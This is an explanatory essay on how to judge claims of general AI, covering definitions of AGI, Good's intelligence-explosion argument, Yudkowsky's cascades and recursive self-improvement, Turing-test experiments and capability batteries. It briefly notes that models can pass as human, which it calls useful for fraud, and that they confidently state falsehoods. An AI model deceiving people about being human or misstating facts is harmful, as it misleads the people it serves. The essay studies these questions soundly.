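# What would count as convincing evidence of general AI: breadth, speed and self-feeding capability gains

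## What do "general AI" and "a cascade of capability gains" mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. A program that can only play chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Researchers and companies disagree about how good such a system has to be, which tasks count, and how much it must do without help. Some also expect that an AI able to do an engineer's work would help to build its own successor, and that the successor would be better at that work. A series of improvements in which each helps to cause the next is a cascade of capability gains. A visible cascade might convince people that AGI exists even if test scores have not, but whether it should convince them depends on what they mean by both terms.

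### How the term AGI arose

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper warning that self-copying molecular factories and advanced AI could together start an arms race too fast for governments to control. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system had to be able to replace people in tasks like running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

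Four years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007. The AGI they describe has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built.

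The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. The charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The three definitions disagree about some systems. A system that answers any question as well as a good professional, but stops after each answer and waits for the next question, might meet Gubrud's definition, since he wrote of systems that people use. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it is hardly autonomous. A system that keeps learning new kinds of task by itself but never gets beyond the level of a ten-year-old could meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which sets no human level, while failing the other two. OpenAI's definition counts only work that someone would pay for, and only most of that, so a system could meet it and still be hopeless at many things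 that people do for themselves or for each other.

OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company had published new principles by April 2026 that put less weight on AGI than its charter did.

"General AI" is hard to define partly because generality and intelligence are different properties. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at one narrow thing, while the first large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers those early models AGI already, because he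 thinks only generality matters. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take several months. People who hold these two views can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

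The idea that AI might improve itself is older than the term AGI. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" in which machines leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them.

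Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine well above human level, one that outperforms everyone at everything. He guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. An argument that goes from human-level AI to an explosion relies heavily on that guess.

Good's argument has a second gap, at the word "unquestionably". It shows that the machine could make a better machine, but not that the following steps would be as large. If each generation found only half as much improvement as the one before, the gains would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Every machine would be better than the one before it, but there would be no explosion. Whether the steps shrink or grow depends on how hard further improvement becomes. Economists' growth equations can express this,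 but Good's definition cannot settle it. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that reveals little about the mechanism, since nobody had built the machine that was supposed to start it.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to distinguish the ways progress can suddenly jump. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. In a cascade, as Yudkowsky used the word, one thing leads to a different thing. For example, farming made trade regular, regular trade led to records of debt, and records of debt led to writing. He added that progress can speed up without anything pushing harder. Someone searching at a steady pace may reach a place where each find lies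 next to another, or as he put it, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". A steep graph of progress is therefore not enough to show that an AI is improving itself.

A cycle repeats the same step, with the output going back in as input. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, and some of them split further atoms. The average number of new fissions that one fission causes is *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi calculated that adding the 57th layer would bring *k* above 1, and it did. At a *k* of only 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off.

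An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Insights can lead to other insights, but they do not cycle, because repeating Newton's step would not produce a calculus twice as strong.

A day later, Yudkowsky added recursion, in which the system being improved is also the one doing the improving. His example was an optimising compiler, a program that turns other programs into faster machine code, running on its own code. Normally the gain stops after one pass. But suppose the compiler never has time to look for every possible speed-up, so a faster version finds more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. The gains die out despite the recursion because each one yields a further gain only one fifth as large, which amounts to a *k* of 0.2.

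Yudkowsky himself pointed out that the reactor comparison is weak because discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another. A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and there is no common unit for counting how many discoveries one discovery causes. He thought one might still look at the process as a whole and estimate an average *k*. Readers replied in the comments that Fermi had a physical model precise enough to predict the layer at which the reactor would sustain a chain reaction, and that nobody had anything like it for AI. Others observed that computers already help people build better computers, and that advances in technology have long led to further advances. Both replies seem right. Some feedback is always present, so finding it in an AI laboratory proves very little without evidence of how strong it is.

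"Cascade of capability gains" is broader than Yudkowsky's "cascade". It covers any series of AI improvements in which each one helps cause the next, whether the steps repeat or differ. When AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. "Intelligence explosion" is best reserved for recursive self-improvement that is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

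### Three conditions

A cascade of capability gains could be a sign of AGI only if the gains are rapid, human-general (covering the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn), and self-feeding, meaning that earlier gains help produce later ones. Observers have to check each condition separately, because any one can be true without the others.

Gains can be rapid without being broad or self-feeding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, a large improvement over earlier programs. But it did only that job, and human researchers had designed it. "Rapid" also needs a yardstick. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years that earlier progress would have needed to produce it. If a score had been rising by 5 points a year,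 a sudden gain of 50 points beyond the trend would be a ten-year jump. Progress can also be rapid without a jump if the trend is steep but steady.

A model can gain breadth slowly. For example, a company could pay specialists in every profession to write training examples, so that its model gets slightly better each year at law, nursing, bookkeeping and everything else. After thirty years, the model might be able to do most of what people can do. It could then meet Gubrud's definition of general AI, even though its gains were neither rapid nor self-feeding.

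EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, had feedback without the other two. It worked by rules of thumb, and it had further rules for inventing and changing rules, including the rule-changing rules themselves. It designed fleets that won a war-game championship, and it also worked on the layout of computer chips. It then stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, even though Lenat pruned its rules by hand.

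The hardest case to tell from a true cascade is one in which gains are fast and broad but don't feed themselves. METR's briefing credits much of the recent progress in language models to scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power and more data. A company that buys ten times as many chips may, within a year, get a model that is better at medicine, law and programming. But money caused those gains, and they stop if the spending stops. Test results can show speed and breadth, but they can't establish on their own that earlier gains caused later ones.

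### What AGI is, what would show it, and what would follow

People often treat these questions as one. METR's briefing lists definitions of AGI based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. These are possible consequences of AGI. A company could own a fully general system and earn little because rivals had one too, or it could earn a fortune from a narrow system. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar complaint about the proposal that a machine has reached AGI when it can go online and work out how to make a million dollars. She calls this a "misguided definition of human-level intelligence".

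A cascade, too, would be a consequence of AGI rather than part of its definition. None of the three definitions from 1997, 2007 and 2018 mentions self-improvement, and Gubrud discussed it separately, as something that human-equivalent systems would probably be able to do. Treating a cascade as evidence of AGI means reasoning from an effect back to its cause, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles from a rash. The evidence is strong only if we are much more likely to see a cascade when AGI exists than when it does not.

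METR raises the possibility that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, in which case a cascade of capability gains could begin before AGI arrived. AGI might also arrive without a cascade. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that matched the middle of that group at everything could fairly be called general, but it could be useless at designing AI models, as most people are. A cascade is therefore one possible sign of AGI, but many definitions do not require it. If a system met one of those definitions, the absence of a cascade would be weak evidence that it was not AGI.

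### Terms for measuring progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring scheme, used for comparing models. If the tasks are public, a model's training data may include them, and the model may then score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test items that developers have never seen.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. After that, it cannot show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test measures, or whether progress has sped up.

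The harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a test. The same model can get very different scores in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare attributing a harness's gains to the model with deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use.

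A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks. A single score can hide a jagged profile, in which a model performs very well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find easy.

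A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes. The figure depends on which tasks the testers choose, and they mostly choose well-specified tasks where a program or a clear marking scheme can check success.

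## Why not trust impressions of intelligence?

Impressions of an AI model's intelligence are unreliable, though anyone can form one in a few minutes of chat and a good benchmark takes months to build. People credit simple programs with minds, but they also make the opposite mistake and stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Expertise helps only to a limited extent, since experienced programmers have misjudged even whether AI tools sped up their own work.

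### ELIZA and the Turing test

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for studying how people and machines converse, and it became famous as a chatbot by accident. ELIZA worked by matching patterns. Under one rule described in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), when the input contained "you are", the program added whatever came next to the end of "What makes you think I am". It also swapped "your" for "my", so someone who typed "You are entitled to your opinion" would get back "What makes you think I am entitled to my opinion?", even though the program had no information about what an opinion is.

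Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with it. The tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum had anticipated it a few years earlier, when he remarked that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool observers, and that their success could be measured by multiplying the share of observers fooled by how long they stay fooled.

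The test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 comes close to that measure. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could answer. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. If judges can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing guessed that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

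Jones and Bergen (2026) report a controlled version of this experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the first results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays participants in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge held two conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to decide. This test is harder for the machine than one with a single witness, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person.

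Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus some background information. Others also received a persona: they were to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, judges took the machine for the person in these percentages of cases:

| AI system | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
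|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges guessing at random would choose the machine half the time, so a result near 50% could just mean that nobody was paying attention. The researchers included ELIZA to check for this. Judges did much better than chance against it, so they could spot a weak imitation. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, but ELIZA only 17%.

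A pass shows that a model can be mistaken for a human stranger in a short written conversation. This ability is real and useful for fraud, but it shows much less about intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, though the persona did not improve its knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o, one of the best language models of 2024, did no better than a pattern-matching program from the 1960s. We would not expect either result if the test were a good measure of intelligence.

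The judges also paid little attention to intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by the witness's writing style, and their verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness as the human for not knowing something. A very knowledgeable machine therefore has to hide its knowledge to pass. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing it with the polite chatbots they had used, so the same program might have fared differently ten years earlier. Judges on Prolific identified ELIZA correctly 73% of the time, which left it only three percentage points short of meeting Turing's forecast.

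Jones and Bergen deny that simple tricks can explain the whole result, since a model that passes has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This is a reasonable point, but nobody had given those people a character to play, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched the model if they had had the same instructions. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

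### Moving the goalposts

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, which flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match the following year.

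The Turing test went the same way in 2025. A forum post sharing the result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, included the view that nobody should say AI had passed until it did so under stricter conditions. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, said that fooling people for a few minutes "is not the measure of intelligence, and never was". Decades earlier, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review comparing brains with artificial neural networks, describes a similar shift in image generation, games and protein folding, where people turned to other questions once machines reached human performance.

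Judges who are suspicious of machines can mistake a person for one. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots, two people took part for comparison, and at least one judge rated each of them as a machine.

It is fair to demand a harder test when the old one turns out to measure something other than what people cared about. Hofstadter cared about general intelligence and assumed that chess at the highest level required it. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. It could do nothing except play chess, so it was right to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. Someone who had said in 1979 that playing chess well was itself intelligence would have had less reason to change their mind because a computer had won.

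Three questions help tell a correction from an evasion: did the critic make the same objection before the machine passed, would ordinary people pass the new test, and would any result satisfy the critic? Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, does fairly well on these questions. In 2014, after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, he proposed testing whether a program could watch an unfamiliar video and answer questions about it. After the 2025 result he was still asking for such a test. He estimated that a good version might cost $25 million or $50 million to build, and offered to bet that no current system would come close to a person seeing the material for the first time. Models have improved since, so he might lose that bet now, but he did commit to a test that could prove him wrong.

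### The case that human-level AI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues think many critics have raised the standard for general intelligence beyond what people themselves could meet. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in *Nature* on 2 February 2026. The four authors come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They argue that an AI can be generally intelligent without being perfect or thinking the way people do. It doesn't have to be able to do every task, since no person can do that either. It also doesn't need superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of any human.

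Chen and colleagues don't believe that any one test could settle the matter. They propose to judge an AI as we judge people, by accumulating evidence. Johnson, who summarised the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers:

- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
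- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the best language models have already reached expert level. They do not require the superhuman level, because hardly anyone reaches it.

The comment also answers several objections. Some critics say that models only recombine the text they were trained on, and Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new problems whose answers nobody had published. Others say that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice. They grant that models do little unless someone prompts them, but they think an oracle that speaks only when questioned could still be intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* lists other objections they answer, including that models lack a sense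 of self and that they confidently state falsehoods ("hallucinate"), though people have false memories too and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

These answers work better for "general intelligence" than for AGI. An oracle that never acts on its own may be intelligent, but it would not meet OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to Chen and colleagues, notes that they slip from one term to the other. Its larger objection is that intelligence is a tangle of different abilities, so the question of whether a machine has it is faulty.

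### The replies in *Nature*

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to judging people and language models by the same outward signs. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we do have another explanation for language models, since engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for the system's behaviour.

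Vannacci's argument sets a standard that perhaps nothing could meet. If a machine's behaviour has a cause, a good enough account of the mechanism will explain it, however intelligent the machine is. A complete theory of the brain would explain human behaviour too, but it would hardly show that nobody had been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain which problems it can solve, just as knowing that evolution favours survival and reproduction doesn't explain how people do algebra. The argument is more useful when applied to particular results, such as a high exam score from a model that saw the questions in training.

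Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes (*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their reply in *Nature*). In a 1964 experiment they cite, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. But it would be rash to infer that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

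In a more recent experiment, people and language models both rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust judgements based on behaviour. Yet the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, in cases chosen to reveal it. The experiment therefore supports better behavioural tests, including ones with doubtful or missing information, at least as much as it supports looking inside the models.

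Philosophers discussing the comment at Daily Nous raised John Searle's more radical version of the worry. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Outsiders wrongly think he understands the questions. Whether or not this shows that computers can't understand anything, it doesn't affect a definition of AGI that only concerns what a system can do. The man would meet such a definition if he could answer any question as well as an expert, even though he doesn't understand Chinese.

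Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. This oversimplifies the history, because that description fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition better than Gubrud's, which is ten years older. The studies they cite to show that AI can perform only a small fraction of the tasks in most occupations date from 2023, so they cannot count against the models of 2026. Their objection that models need people to set tasks and correct mistakes is more serious, because a typical exam doesn't test whether a model can do these things itself.

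### Does more evidence solve the problem?

Accumulated evidence is better than a single conversation if the pieces are independent. Suppose a system passes ten tests, and each pass is twice as likely if the system is generally intelligent as if it is not. If the tests are independent, the ten passes multiply the odds that it is generally intelligent by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if the system passed all ten because its training data contained similar questions, the passes together are little stronger evidence than a single pass, which would only double the odds. Evaluators therefore have to judge how close the tests are to being independent when they combine the results.

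Chen and colleagues point out that we judge people by accumulating evidence too. This works because we know which human abilities go together. A teenager who wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad can almost certainly also follow the plot of a film, notice when a friend is upset and learn a new card game, so nobody needs to test these things. A language model's medal may be just as genuine, but it is much weaker evidence of other abilities, because models can be strong in some areas and weak in others. The tiers seem convincing partly because abilities cluster in people.

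A ladder of tiers also assumes that every system ranks above or below a person, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions. On such a scale, narrow AI ranks below us because it can do so few tasks, even when it outperforms us at some of them. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes a proposal in *Science* to abandon the ladder and evaluate whether a system suits a given role, empowers the people who work with it, and benefits society. These may be better questions for deciding how to use AI, but the answers wouldn't tell us whether a system can do what people can do.

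The tiers mix achievements that have a published marking scheme, such as a gold medal, with ones that depend on someone's impression, such as whether a conversation is "adequate" or practical reasoning "competent". People also rely on impressions when they weigh successes against failures. Chen and colleagues and their critics broadly agree that models get excellent exam results and also make strange mistakes. They disagree about whether the mistakes are the kind of imperfection that people have too or proof that something essential is missing. More exam results won't resolve this. It would help to know in advance how much each kind of failure should count, but neither side has said.

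Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that people disagree more about a vague destination as they get closer to it. Two people driving from Edinburgh to London can agree on the route for hundreds of miles, then find out at the edge of the city that one meant the suburbs and the other Trafalgar Square. In 1997 nobody needed a precise definition of AGI to see that Deep Blue did not qualify. Today's models meet some definitions and fail others, and, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, there is still no generally accepted empirical test. This vagueness also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone agrees that it is near. If Irving is right, we should expect more disagreement about what counts as AGI as AI gets closer to human abilities. But more disagreement would be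 poor evidence that AGI is close, because companies that profit from claiming AGI could also provoke it.

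## How can breadth comparable to a person's be measured?

Researchers have two main ways of testing whether an AI system can do as wide a range of things as a person. Some give it a battery of tests like those psychologists give people, with separate scores for abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception. Others give it tasks from paid jobs and compare its work with a professional's. A battery can reveal a missing ability, but high scores don't guarantee that the system can do a job. Tasks from paid jobs are better evidence of that, but only for the jobs sampled. In both cases, the designers have to decide how to combine the results and which people to compare the system with, and these decisions can change the conclusion even when the system's answers stay the same.

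### A battery of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing whose work the paper draws on, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models who has thereby endorsed a standard that a machine could meet.

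The battery follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used account of how human mental abilities are related. Psychologists built it over about a century using factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, if people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember strings of digits well, both tests probably depend on the same ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top.

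Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and count a system that scores 100% as AGI. They divide each ability into separately scored parts. General knowledge has five parts worth 2% each, one of which is science. A model earns 1% for science if it gets the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam (a university-level exam that American pupils take at school) in physics, chemistry or biology, and the full 2% if it does so in any two of them. In arithmetic, a model earns the full 2% if it solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, and the evaluator is satisfied that it didn't memorise the answers.

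Because of these caps, a model can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at something else. A model that knows more chemistry than any chemist gets the same score as a very good school pupil. The paper also describes tasks instead of fixing one dataset, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers by hand, but two evaluators may then give the same model different scores.

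The paper gives these scores, in percentage points of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
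| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 of those points. Another 12, including two in working memory, come from handling images, video and sound, because the researchers scored a version of GPT-4 that could handle only text. It is debatable whether those 12 points measure generality. A person blind from birth would lose most of the marks for vision but would not therefore lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who have their own battery of tests, accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

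The largest gap is long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. The tests include recalling the name of a person the system met yesterday, repeating a shopping list from earlier in the day, and applying a formatting rule the user explained that week. GPT-5 failed because its parameters (the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned) did not change after training, and it started afresh with every session. It also lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article that one of the paper's co-authors helped to write, reports that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models did much better. Most of the points GPT-5 lost for speed were on tasks with images, sound or a mouse, since it reads and writes far faster than people do.

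A model can fail a reasoning test because it can't see the question properly, so some of these scores may reflect perception instead of reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that on a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark when he enlarged them without changing their logic. Poor eyesight can also lower a person's score on a written exam, but this kind of problem is harder to notice in a machine.

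Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would fill every gap except long-term memory storage. They expected that gap to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

A score for a 2026 model would help test this forecast, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, so it does not measure how far AI had got by late 2026.

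### Does a notebook count as memory?

Developers can compensate for a model's lack of memory by giving it long records of earlier work or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Searching for facts also hides the model's inability to recall them reliably.

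Burnell and colleagues want to measure what a system can do without prescribing how. On their view, a system that keeps track of information for a month has a memory, even if the harness stores it in a text file. But tools can change what a test measures. A test of historical knowledge, for example, becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. They propose giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

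This seems the better rule for deciding whether a system is as general as a person, since people rely on notes too, and an accountant who writes everything down can still do the job. But the test then has to last long enough to show whether the workaround fails. A ten-minute memory test would not distinguish a system that learns from one that rereads its notes, though the difference might be obvious after three months on the job.

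### How the choice of average decides the verdict

Suppose that 100 is the level of a well-educated adult. System A scores 90 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth, which is memory. System B scores 60 on all ten. There are several reasonable ways to turn ten scores into one:

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.1 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 57.4 | 60 |
| Minimum | 1 | 60 |

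For the arithmetic mean, we add the ten scores and divide by ten, so A gets (9 × 90 + 1) / 10 = 81.1. For the geometric mean, we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so A gets (90⁹ × 1)^(1/10), or about 57. The minimum is the lowest score, which for A is 1. A is well ahead of B on the arithmetic mean, slightly behind on the geometric mean, and far behind on the minimum. If the pass mark for AGI were 70, A would pass on the arithmetic mean and fail on the other two, even though its answers would be the same.

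*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) puts all three methods into one formula. The formula raises every score to a power *p*, takes the ordinary average, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. A lower *p* makes it harder for strengths to compensate for weaknesses.

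For GPT-5, the formula gives an arithmetic mean of 58% (Fourati used an earlier total, one point higher), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. Fourati recommends averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. For example, a person with poor working memory has trouble reasoning, because reasoning requires holding several things in mind at once.

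The 16% is less informative than it looks. If any score is zero, the true geometric mean is zero, however good the other nine are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zero with one millionth, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, yet no memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%. The formula is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. In an example from Fourati, GPT-5's memory storage rises from 0% to 30% of the human level and nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to over 50%, which greatly overstates the gain in generality.

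Which average is right depends on how the abilities work together in real tasks. If most tasks need all ten, the weakest ability limits performance, and the score should be close to the minimum. For example, a doctor who reasons well but forgets every patient overnight can't run a practice. If most tasks need only a few abilities, and people can take over the rest, the arithmetic mean is a better guide to how much a system can do. Nobody has measured how common each case is, so any single score includes a guess about it.

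Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst part, and say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also accept that weights other than 10% each could be reasonable. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, which is good advice, though the total was easier to remember and repeat.

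### Profiles instead of a single score

DeepMind's approach began with *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework that treats AGI as a matter of degree and rates systems separately on performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as half of skilled adults (the 50th percentile). An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The 2023 framework defined these levels but did not include a set of tests for determining which one a system had reached.

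Burnell and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in March 2026. Their list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, holding back an impulse, switching between approaches)

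The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues don't score attention, metacognition or social cognition separately, and they spread social skills over other abilities. They give 10% of the marks to speed. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed too, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on the hardware and the network.

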